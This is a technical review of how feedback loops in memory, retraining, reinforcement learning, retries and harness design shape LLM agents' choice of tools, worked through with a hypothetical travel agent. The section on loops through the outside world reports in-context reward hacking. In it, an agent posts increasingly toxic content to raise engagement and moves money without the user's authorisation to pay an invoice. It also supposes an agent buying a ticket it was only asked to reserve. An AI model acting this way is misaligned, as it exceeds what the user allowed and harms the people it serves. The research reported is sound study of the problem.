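A tool blacklist is a very simple kind of memory. Many agents store whole records of past tasks and retrieve the ones most similar to the current task. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent learns from its own records. They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network.

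Agents tended to copy the outputs they retrieved, and they copied more closely when the new task was more like the stored one. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may repeat the error and save it again, which makes the error easier to retrieve next time. The table shows the percentage of successful tasks under four rules for what to store.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
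|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed set of correct examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Store only what matches the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The first two agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing new. For the third, the difference was three tasks out of 1,200. To test whether errors in memory were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own past outputs with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and when the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions grew as it completed more tasks. This is good evidence of a feedback loop, because the two versions differed only in whether the examples contained the agent's errors.

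The strictest rule requires the true answer, which a deployed agent seldom has. It also applies to a record only when the agent saves it, and a correct call to Alder can become wrong a month later. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested a rule that deletes a record if the tasks it was retrieved for have gone badly on average. With accurate judgements of success, this raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged success, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1% because the rule also deleted useful records.

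This deletion rule would react slowly to a broken tool, because it averages over a record's whole life. Suppose a record that uses Alder has helped in 90 of 100 tasks, and the rule deletes records whose average falls to one half. If Alder closes, the agent would have to fail 80 times with this record before the rule deleted it. An average over the last 20 uses would reach one half after about nine failures. Xiong and colleagues tested a change in the kinds of task, and performance held up fairly well, but they didn't change the agents' tools.

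### Rules that return after deletion

Agents can also condense their records into general rules, such as "use Birch for budget airlines". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that an error can return after the wrong rule is deleted, which they call error reproduction. The rule guides the agent's actions, the harness records those actions, and the agent later uses the records to derive a new rule with the same error.

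In the travel example, the agent might write "Alder is unreliable, use Birch" when Alder is down for an afternoon. For the next month it searches only with Birch. An engineer deletes the rule, but when the agent next summarises its successful searches, all the recent ones used Birch, so it writes much the same rule again. The records are accurate, and they mislead only because the old rule determined which tool the agent tried.

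Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory: records alone, rules alone, both together, and their own design, Anti-Persistence. Anti-Persistence keeps the records, writes temporary guidance for a task when that seems useful, and discards the guidance afterwards. They tested three open models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

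Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents with Anti-Persistence succeeded in an average of 59.9% of the final tests, compared with 53.5% for agents with records alone, 49.3% for those with both records and rules, and 49.0% for those with rules alone. Adding permanent rules to the records made agents worse on average. But the title overstates the harm, because agents with rules alone did better in all nine combinations than agents without memory, which averaged about 41%.

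A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent kept its guidance after using it. With Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, success was 54.7% when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored the guidance. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding also helped both models on the shopping tasks. Storing guidance did harm, but this comparison doesn't show whether the same errors kept returning in new rules or the agent reused the old rules.

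To look for error reproduction itself, Wang and colleagues traced which rules were in the context when each record was created. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. This is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't establish it, because hard tasks may produce low success rates for both a rule and its descendants even if none of them is wrong. Wang and colleagues also don't have the number of rules in each group, and they call the audit descriptive.

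Their tests of rule quality also gave mixed results. On 30 tasks in simulated phone apps, an agent succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Wrong rules and no rules differed by about one task. On the shopping benchmark, success with rules alone rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 checked each rule before the agent stored it. But adding checked rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

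Anti-Persistence would not by itself solve the problem in the travel example, because it keeps the month of Birch-only searches and could draw the same lesson from them each time. The agent needs a new result from Alder to break the loop. Recording when and under which rule each search took place would also help, since it would show that Alder's absence from the records is not evidence of its quality, good or bad.

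### Automating the usual next step

Some systems turn the most frequent sequences of calls into shortcuts. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2026) recorded 6,014 calls by an agent in the simulated science laboratory and found them highly predictable. For example, the agent followed `go_to` with `look_around` 88.7% of the time. Knowing the previous two actions reduced the uncertainty about the next one from 3.50 bits to 1.93, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

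AutoTool saves time and money by making some of these predictable calls without consulting the language model. It scores each possible next tool with

(1 − α) × frequency score + α × context score

where the frequency score reflects how often that tool has followed the latest calls, and the context score measures how well its description fits the agent's current reasoning. Jia and Li set α to 0.5. If the best score passes a threshold, the software fills in the arguments from earlier results and makes the call. Otherwise the model decides as usual.

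Across three benchmarks, this cut calls to the language model by about 15% to 25%, and in most cases the agent made nearly as much progress on its tasks. The individual shortcuts often failed, especially on household tasks, where only 22% to 30% of the calls with automatically filled arguments succeeded, compared with 67% to 77% on database queries.

Jia and Li describe three typical failures in which the software made a call that followed a common pattern but didn't fit the situation. In one, the agent was carrying a CD that belonged in a safe, and the software tried to put it in a drawer in another part of the room. In another, the software sent the agent to a countertop where the agent already stood. In the third, it tried to open a sink because agents usually open a container after walking to it.

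A change in the tools could make such patterns wrong everywhere at once. If Alder's results have led to a booking call 200 times, that history will still favour the same sequence after Alder starts to return old fares. AutoTool reduces the weight of a sequence after a failure, but a booking call that goes through looks like a success even if the fare was poor. Jia and Li acknowledge that the method may work less well in highly dynamic environments, but they didn't test it with changed tools.

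The paper is also inconsistent about whether shortcuts reinforce themselves. According to one passage, only sequences chosen by the language model strengthen a pattern, which would prevent this. According to another, successful shortcuts strengthen it too. In either case, shortcuts can make up at most 30% of all actions, and the software never takes two in a row, so the language model keeps making new choices that can reveal a better sequence.

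### Retraining on successful recordings

Memory changes what a model reads, while retraining changes its weights. Developers often collect an agent's attempts, keep the successful ones and fine-tune the next version on them. Suppose the travel agent starts by dividing its searches equally between Alder, which succeeds 80% of the time, and Birch, which succeeds 70% of the time. Each new version chooses the tools in the proportions found in the successful recordings. Every round multiplies the ratio of Alder calls to Birch calls by 0.8/0.7, so after n rounds

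Alder's share / Birch's share = (0.8 / 0.7)ⁿ

Alder's share grows from 50% to about 79% after ten rounds and 94% after twenty. A modest difference in quality has produced a strong preference for it, which is reasonable as long as Alder remains better.

If Alder's success rate then falls to 40%, each round multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.7, and the two tools return to equal shares after about five rounds. Recovery takes longer if the preference has been building for longer. After 50 good rounds, Birch would receive only about one search in 800, and recovery would take about 12 rounds, provided Birch still appeared in the training data. With 1,000 searches per round, there would be a 41% chance that a given round at that share contained no successful call to Birch. In that case the next version, trained only on successes, would never choose it.

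A policy that always makes its most probable call gets stuck much sooner. As soon as Alder has more than half of the recordings, every new search goes to Alder, so every later recording is of an Alder call. When Alder's success rate falls to 40%, the training set gets smaller but still contains only Alder calls.

Developers can weaken this loop by keeping failed calls in the data. After twenty rounds and Alder's decline, 1,000 searches would include about 935 calls to Alder, of which 374 succeed, and 65 calls to Birch, of which about 45 succeed. If a model is trained only on the successes, 89% of its examples use Alder. But dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of 40% for Alder and 70% for Birch, which would justify switching to Birch at once. This correction works only if the agent still makes some calls to Birch.

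The calculation assumes that the model copies the proportions in its data exactly and that the tools are equally suited to every task. A real model may behave differently, so the calculation can't replace observations of an agent over twenty rounds of retraining. But experiments support one step in the loop. *BiasBusters*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested seven models on groups of tools that did the same job. The models often favoured one provider or whichever tool came first in the list, and further training on text about a single provider strengthened the preference for that provider. A preference can therefore enter the loop even when the tools don't differ in quality.

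Researchers have studied the same problem in recommender systems, which learn from what people watch or buy after seeing earlier recommendations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) also used a simulation, though one with many users and products. They found that retraining on this data made users' choices more alike without making the users better off.

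*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory of models whose deployment changes the distribution of the data. A model is performatively stable if no other model better fits the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An agent that calls only Alder is stable because its recordings contain only calls to Alder, but a different policy might serve users far better. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably bowl-shaped. Language models' loss functions don't have this shape, so the theory shows how a poor policy can sustain itself but doesn't predict whether a particular agent will settle on one.

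### Reinforcement learning that abandons a tool

In RL, the model produces its own training data throughout, so a tool can disappear from that data within a single training run. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports this in a model that could call a tool to locate objects in an image. Early in training, the model used the tool in about 20% of cases. By step 80, this had fallen to nearly 2%, while accuracy on questions about spatial relations rose to 59.2%. The same happened with a larger set of training questions.

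Because accuracy improved, the model may have been right to stop calling the tool. It may have learned to answer from the image alone, which would have made the tool less useful. But rarely calling the tool becomes a problem if the tool later improves or the questions change. Many RL methods have the model answer the same question several times and reinforce the answers that score best. The model can learn from these attempts that the tool helps only if at least one of them calls it. With eight attempts, this happens 83% of the time if the rate of tool use is 20%, but only 15% of the time if the rate is 2%.

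A model may also abandon a tool because it hasn't yet learned to use it. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes this as a "learning trap" for models that work with images. Early attempts to use visual tools often fail and receive less reward than answers based on text alone. The model then makes fewer attempts and never becomes skilled, which is the hot stove effect during training. The paper proposes an extra reward for using visual tools on questions where the model has rarely tried them.

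Other experiments show that rewarding a model only for correct answers can leave its tools unused. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with this reward often skipped its tools and guessed from the original image. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examined 370 questions that a model got wrong both without its zoom tool and with the tool available. In 271 of them, the model never called the tool when it was available. Calling it would have corrected some of these answers, but the count doesn't show how many. In the other 99, the model called the tool and still failed.

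Rewarding the model for using a tool can create the opposite problem. *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) tried simply rewarding zooming in, and the model zoomed far too often, filled its context with irrelevant details, and became less accurate for a while. Rewarding useful calls avoids this better than rewarding calls in general, but someone has to decide which calls were useful, and that judgement can go out of date when the tool changes.

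Tool use can also collapse for reasons other than selective sampling. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) found that small models began to mix up the special markers that begin a tool call or end a message. The models stopped producing valid calls even though they still had the underlying skill. Supervised training on tool use beforehand made this less common. RL can also increase tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model that solved number puzzles went from less than one working call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy rose too. Whether RL increases or reduces tool use seems to depend on whether the tool earns the model more reward at its current level of skill.

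### Retries that keep a shared service down

So far, the tool has behaved the same however often agents call it. But a server has limited capacity, and agents that respond to failures with more calls can cause further failures. If a client makes up to three retries and each attempt fails with probability f, the expected number of attempts per request is

1 + f + f² + f³

This is 1.9 at a failure rate of 50% and 3.4 at 90%, so the extra load is greatest when the server is least able to handle it.

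Suppose Alder can handle 1,000 calls a minute and normally receives 500. When calls exceed its capacity, a queue builds up, and so many replies arrive after the client has timed out that 90% of attempts fail. A short network fault makes every call fail for a few minutes. Clients try each request up to four times, so the load rises to 2,000 calls a minute. After engineers repair the network, 90% of attempts still fail because Alder is overloaded, and the 500 requests produce about 1,720 calls a minute. The overload therefore continues, even though real demand is only half of Alder's capacity. Demand would have to fall below about 290 requests a minute before the service could recover by itself.

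Engineers call this a metastable failure. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) defined it as a failure in which a trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has ended. Retries are a common example of such a loop. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) identified 22 of these failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. In ordinary computer systems, the software that retries usually follows simple fixed rules.

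Several features of AI agents could make overload worse. Retries in different layers multiply. If the harness makes four attempts for each call and the model then repeats the call twice, one request can produce 12 attempts. Agents that use the same model may also react in the same way at the same time. If Alder fails and all its users switch to Birch, 500 extra requests a minute could overload Birch as well. An agent that calls several tools to be safe, as GPT-5.5 often did in Ye's test, adds to the load on all of them even when nothing is wrong. These effects are inferred, and their size would depend on how many of a service's clients are agents.

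An agent that records Alder's failures during the overload may avoid it for weeks afterwards, and a developer who retrains on that day's successful recordings will have few examples that use Alder. A temporary capacity problem can therefore start the slower feedback loops in memory and training.

The usual remedies limit retries or spread them out. In the example, a limit of one retry per request would reduce the load at a 90% failure rate from 1,720 to 950 calls a minute, just below Alder's capacity, so the queue could clear. Limiting total retries to, for instance, 10% of all requests would keep the load at 550. Clients can also wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that they don't all retry at once. A circuit breaker is software that stops all calls to a failing service. After a pause, it lets one test call through and resumes normal calls if that one succeeds. This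 protects the server from overload and still lets the agent learn that the service has recovered, which a permanent ban would prevent.

### Loops through the outside world

An agent's calls can also change the conditions under which it makes later calls. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model gets better at pursuing its goal over a series of steps, with no change to its weights, and causes harmful side effects in the process. In one of their examples, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more provocative. Engagement rises, but the posts also become more toxic.

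In another of their examples, an agent tries to pay an invoice, but the payment tool returns an error because the account has too little money. The agent then moves money from another account without the user's authorisation, and the payment succeeds. By the measures used in most of the tests described so far, the agent adapted well, because it noticed the failure, tried something else and completed the task. Pan and colleagues demonstrated such behaviour in tool-using agents in simulated environments, not in real accounts.

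A changed tool can trigger the same sequence. If Alder stops accepting reservations without payment, an agent told to hold a seat might buy a ticket instead. Training on successful recordings would then reinforce the purchase, unless the test of success also covers side effects. Limits in the harness, such as requiring the user's approval for any payment, can stop this loop at the start because they apply regardless of why the agent attempts the action.

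Agents' choices may also affect which tools survive, because operators close services that don't bring in users. If most agents choose Alder because of a learned preference, Birch may lose the income it needs to stay open, even if it has become the better service. Choosing Alder would then be correct, because Birch would no longer exist. This last loop is speculative, but it would be the hardest to reverse, since new sampling can't bring back a tool that has closed.

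## Experiments on preparing agents for changing tools

Developers can prepare an agent for changed tools by training the model to respond better to surprises, by storing facts about the tools separately so that software can update them without retraining, or by having the harness supply better information and run its own checks. Experiments with ToolEVO and perturbation-augmented fine-tuning have shown that small models can learn to handle disruptions like those in their training. For deployed agents, it matters more whether preparation also helps with kinds of change that training left out, and with tools that change permanently instead of failing at random.

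### Training on randomised tools

Robotics researchers often train robots in simulators, where friction, weight and lighting never quite match the real world. In domain randomisation, they vary these properties at random during training, over a range wide enough to include the real conditions, so that the robot can't rely on one value. For the travel agent, this would mean practice tasks in which Alder's description and the other tools on the list keep changing.

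Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, applied this idea to tool calls. They defined 22 alterations and linked each one to a reported software fault or a published study. The alterations affect four things:

- the text, through typos in the request or reworded descriptions
- the list of tools, through an extra tool with the same name or a similar function
- the tools' names and advertised costs or speeds, which make the wrong tool look attractive
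- the execution of the first call, which returns an error such as a timeout, a refused login or a notice that an argument is no longer valid

The researchers used only the first three kinds in training, because they could write those into fixed examples, and kept execution errors for the test. They started from ToolRL, an existing RL recipe for the small model Qwen2.5-3B, and replaced its about 4,000 clean examples with altered ones, leaving the algorithm and settings unchanged. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 199 short tasks, calculated from the reported accuracies and losses.

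| Training | Clean tasks | Misleading names and costs | Execution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| SFT, clean examples | 59.8 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| RL, clean examples | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| RL, altered examples | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| RL, half clean and half altered | 65.8 | 29.4 | 42.6 |

Training on altered examples did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean tasks. It also raised accuracy after execution errors from 32.3% to 41.2%, although the training included no such errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence, and their failure counts support that explanation. In 1,194 tests with an execution error, the model trained on clean examples gave up without a second call 380 times and made a wrong call 428 times. The model trained on altered examples gave up about 240 times, made a wrong call about 462 times, and produced 106 more correct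 answers.

Part of this gain only makes up for damage from ordinary training. The model without fine-tuning scored 37.1% after an execution error, and RL on clean examples lowered this to 32.3%. The model given the altered training scored about 4 points higher than the one without fine-tuning, a difference within the reported margins of error. SFT on clean examples did far more harm. That model solved 60% of clean tasks but almost never made a correct second call after an error. Its recovery was even weaker than that of the SFT model that Lv and colleagues trained.

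The test's design also favours retrying. Each task contains exactly one execution error, on the first call, and the model gets full credit if its next call is correct. By this description, a program that repeated every failed call would lose no credit. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, but in practice a refused login usually stays refused. The experiment therefore shows that training can carry over to an unfamiliar kind of temporary fault, but not that the model can cope with a tool that has changed permanently.

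Training on a particular kind of change helped agents handle it better than training on other kinds. When Zhou and colleagues trained agents only on altered text and tool lists, accuracy with misleading names and costs rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included misleading names and costs raised it to 30.3%. But training with duplicate tool names didn't reduce the losses those names caused.

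### Learning when to retry and when to switch

An agent that always retries will waste its calls if Alder has closed. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore built tests in which the right response to a failure varies. In some tasks, every tool remains usable and a retry can succeed. In others, the software blocks one tool for the whole task, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the rest, the software blocks every useful tool, and the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person.

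Tools that aren't blocked still return a fault on 40% of calls, up to five times per task and at most twice in a row for the same tool. Six of the nine fault types are visible errors, and the other three silently return missing, outdated or wrong values. Seven models attempted ten sets of tasks without retraining, and scores were lower with faults in 69 of the 70 combinations. The small model Qwen3-4B had the largest fall, from 71.9% to 25.2%.

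Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with RL on 937 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, starting with tasks that needed retries and gradually adding blocked tools. The original model seldom recovered by itself, so they added advice, called Bayesian Tool Memory, to its prompt during training. The advice includes estimates of how often tasks still succeeded after each type of error from each tool. It also lists alternative tools and gives rules, such as retrying at least once before trying anything else. The table shows the success rates on 402 new tasks.

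| Version | No faults | Faults | Faults, with extra alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Original model with advice | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| After RL, without advice | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| After RL, with advice | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Adding the advice to the prompt raised success under faults by 16.8 points. Without the advice in the prompt, what the model had retained in its weights raised success by 6.3 points. Combining the two worked best, and neither measurably reduced success when there were no faults. The advice increased token use under faults by more than half, partly because the agent made more attempts to recover.

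The training and test tasks used the same fault types at the same rates, so the main result concerns disruptions the model had practised. When the researchers moved the trained model to other domains without new advice, it gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points (three tasks out of 200) on a function-calling benchmark. The combined system still led by 9 points on the shop tasks when only 5% of calls were faulty, so the benefit there doesn't depend on an extreme fault rate.

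The advice raised success by 18 to 25 points for timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed replies. It helped less with silent faults, raising success by only 2.7 points for outdated values and lowering it by 4.6 points for wrong values. RL training then added 10.5 points for wrong values. This result comes from a single training run, so it is only a hint that training may help with faults where explicit advice is of little use.

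The experiment doesn't show that the model learned to stop when no tool could help. The reward function gave no credit for a correct refusal, much like the one Lv and colleagues used. Retries are also safer in the simulation than in practice, because a simulated call that returns a visible error never takes effect.

Blocked tools make this a better test of adaptation than one with only temporary faults, because the agent must abandon a tool that will not recover during the task. But the software chooses which tool to block separately for each task, and the fault rates stay the same, so the test does not include tools that work for many tasks and then decline.

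Chen and colleagues also describe NoisyAgent, the method in *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), as the closest work to theirs. It adds faults such as timeouts and wrong values during RL and schedules their difficulty, but it doesn't control whether the agent should retry or switch. When faults are purely random, a model can earn a reward for blind retrying because the fault happened to disappear, or lose one after a sensible retry because the fault happened to persist. This training prepares a model for noisy tools, but not necessarily for changed ones.

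### Tool statistics outside the weights

A separate store can change after every task while the weights stay fixed. Chen and colleagues tested this with a reliability counter that estimates how often tasks recover after a given error. It divides the number of tasks that recovered by the number that had the error, with a starting allowance for when data is scarce.

They compared the parts of the advice on all 1,339 shop tasks, without the extra alternative tools. Success was 23.2% with no advice and 24.9% with the estimates alone. It rose to 33.7% with the list of alternatives and the rules, when every estimate was set to the same neutral value. When software updated those estimates after each task by counting results, success reached 40.8%, even though the agent began with no data on how reliable its tools were.

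This is direct evidence that a reliability counter can help an agent. However, the software got each task's outcome from the benchmark, and the operator of a real travel agent often wouldn't know whether a task had succeeded. The counter also records the result of the whole task as the tool's own success or failure. And because old results count as much as new ones, a long good record would hide a recent decline, as with the averages that Xiong and colleagues used to delete old memories.

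Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhGPO*, built a store that does fade. They borrowed the idea from ants, which mark successful routes with a scent, called pheromone, that evaporates over time. The software records a value τ for each link from one tool to the next. When a successful attempt uses the link, the software updates the value:

τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + αq

Here ρ is the fading rate, α sets how much new evidence counts, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the attempt matched a reference solution. A floor and a ceiling keep τ within limits. During training, the probability of choosing the next tool a after history h is proportional to

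π(a | h) × τ^β

where β sets how strongly the stored values influence the choice. Suppose the model gives Alder and Birch equal probability, their links have values of 4 and 1, and β is 0.7. The stored values then raise Alder's share from 50% to 73%. A second set of values, based on attempts at similar tasks, adjusts the first.

On Toolathlon, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with PhGPO completed 20.3% of the test tasks. It completed 16.7% without the stored values and 16.3% with values that never faded, so keeping the values permanently was no better than having none. Freezing them after the progressive phase of training gave 18.7%. These results favour fading, but Toolathlon has only 108 tasks, so the difference between fading and never fading is at most about four tasks.

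The tools in this test ran in a simulator and didn't change. Letting old statistics fade removed traces of the model's earlier habits as training improved it. Li and colleagues leave tools with evolving interfaces to future work. Their result supports this fading while an agent is learning, but the test didn't measure how well the agent follows changes in its tools.

The update rule also has a weakness that would matter if the tools did change. In the formula and the published algorithm, a link's value fades only when a successful attempt uses that link. If Alder closed, no attempt through Alder would succeed, and its links would keep their high values. The paper's charts describe unused links as fading too, so the actual program may differ from the algorithm. A store meant for changing tools would have to lower old values on a schedule or after failures.

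### How quickly to forget

A simpler score makes it possible to calculate the cost of forgetting too quickly or too slowly. Let m be the harness's estimate of Alder's success rate. After each call, it sets

m ← (1 − ρ)m + ρx

where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true success rate p stays constant, m fluctuates around it with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) · ρ / (2 − ρ))

If the rate instead falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the average value of m after n more calls is 0.3 + 0.6(1 − ρ)ⁿ. The table compares three fading rates. The threshold is 0.6, Birch's success rate, because Birch looks like the better tool when m is below it.

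| Fading rate ρ | Usual fluctuation while Alder works | Calls after the break until m averages below 0.6 | Failures in a row that push m from 0.9 to below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 points | 69 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 7 points | 7 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 13 points | 2 | 2 |

With a rate of 0.01, chance failures hardly affect the estimate, but the agent needs about 69 calls to a broken Alder before it prefers Birch. With a rate of 0.3, it needs only two. But a working Alder that fails 10% of the time will also fail twice in a row about once every 110 calls, and the agent would then leave the better tool.

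Li and colleagues found that a fading rate of about 0.01 worked best in PhGPO. But their formula and purpose differ from this simple score's, and their tools never changed, so we can't infer the right rate for a travel agent from their result. The best rate depends on how often real tools break and how noisy their results are, both of which vary by tool. A harness could keep a fast and a slow average for each tool and run extra tests when the two diverge.

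What the software fades also matters, because a low single score could mean either that a tool has a poor record or that nobody has tried it lately. If the harness keeps separate counts of successes and failures, it can shrink both over time. Suppose Birch has 60 successes and 40 failures, and both counts shrink to a tenth after some months without calls, leaving 6 and 4. The estimated success rate is still 60%, but its uncertainty has grown from about 5 percentage points to about 15. A rule that occasionally tries uncertain tools, such as the upper confidence bound, would then be more likely to call Birch again.

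### Harness information during training

A reliability record can tell an agent which tool to use, but the agent also has to write a valid call. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, studied how the information in the harness affects what a model learns about its tools. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on simulated household tasks, using two forms of RL and 13 tools with names such as `Go` and `Take`. The researchers built three harnesses:

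- The basic harness gives each tool a one-line description.
- The middle harness also lists, at every step, the tools that the agent can currently use.
- The full harness adds detailed descriptions, including what must be true before each call, and states which object the agent is carrying.

After training, each model was tested in the same harness with altered tools. A mild change renamed the tools and their arguments, for example from `Go` to `NavigateTo`. A stronger change also merged the 13 tools into five. To move to a drawer, the agent now had to call `ReceptacleControl` and set its `action` argument to `navigate_to`. The prompt always described the current tools, and every original function remained available.

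The model trained in the basic harness handled the new names but not the merged tools. The table shows the results with the merged tools for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained with GiGPO, a form of RL that assigns credit to individual steps as well as whole attempts.

| Harness in training and testing | Fall in success rate | Calls in an invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 47.8 points | 81.2% |
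| Middle | 45.2 points | 75.1% |
| Full | 17.3 points | 4.3% |

Training on fixed tools with the simpler form of RL, which gives every step of an attempt the same credit, made the model worse at using the merged tools. After training in the basic harness, it completed 2.7% of tasks with those tools, compared with 13.5% without any training.

The model trained in the basic harness sometimes called tools that had never existed, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, instead of the `Go` it had learned or the new `ReceptacleControl`. It had evidently learned a general style of call that overrode the current tool description.

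The full harness largely prevented this, although its training tools were as fixed as those of the basic harness. A model can therefore be prepared for a new interface without varied practice. The detailed descriptions were probably responsible, since the list of usable tools alone had little effect and knowing which object it carries shouldn't help an agent format a call. The model may have learned to rely on the descriptions during training because they contained information it needed. Even so, 34.9% of its correctly formatted calls were impossible at the point in the task when it made them, which accounts for much of the remaining loss.

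The full harness stayed in place during the test, so the better information it provided then could also explain the advantage. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues kept the original tools, trained models in the basic harness and added the extra information only afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with the simpler form of RL had a success rate 22.5 points below that of a model trained in the full harness from the start. Training a smaller model further in the full harness, with 20% of the original training budget, raised its success rate from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below the result of using the full harness from the start. A developer who improves the descriptions after training may therefore gain less than expected.

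Kim and colleagues found the same general pattern on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the performance of a model trained with little harness information fell from 54.7% to 33.5% after a schema change. But the full harness relies on a list of usable tools, which the household simulator calculates at each step and few real services offer. People also have to write the detailed descriptions and keep them current. The test covers one permanent change, announced in the prompt, between training and use. It doesn't show what would happen if Alder changed while its detailed description stayed the same.

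### Live checks and scheduled retries

A harness can reduce that danger by requesting each server's current tool list and comparing it with the descriptions it shows the model, looking for changes in names, arguments and output formats. If Alder has renamed `date`, the harness can update the prompt before the model makes a failed call. By contrast, the check that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested with an agent compares the model's call with a description the harness already holds.

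Comparing descriptions can't reveal a silent change, so the harness has to call the tool and examine the result. It might request a fare from Alder and compare it with the fare on the airline's website. If Alder returns yesterday's fares on one search in five, a single test call has a 20% chance of catching the fault and ten independent calls have an 89% chance. Some tools are harder to test. For example, the harness can't safely check a booking tool by buying a ticket unless the operator provides a test mode.

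Scheduled retries apply the same kind of test call to tools that the agent has dropped. Suppose Alder closes for D searches and the agent uses Birch meanwhile. The harness tests Alder every m searches, at a cost of c successful searches per test. When Alder recovers, it again succeeds 90% of the time compared with 60% for Birch, so each search before the next test loses 0.3 successes on average. The agent waits m/2 searches on average, which makes the total expected loss

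cD / m + 0.15m

The loss is lowest when m = √(cD / 0.15). If each test uses up a customer's search that Birch would have had a 60% chance of completing, and the closure lasts 1,000 searches, the best interval is about 63 searches and the agent loses about 19 successes. If the harness instead makes a separate test call that counts as a loss of a hundredth of a successful search, the best interval is about eight searches and the loss falls to between two and three successes.

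The best interval between tests grows with the square root of the closure's length. The harness doesn't know that length in advance, so it makes sense to test soon after the first failure and wait longer after each failed test. The waits need an upper limit, or the agent could miss a recovery for months.

A schedule that covers only dropped tools would miss a silent improvement in Birch. To catch one, the harness has to run some searches on both tools and compare the fares, even when Alder appears to work perfectly.
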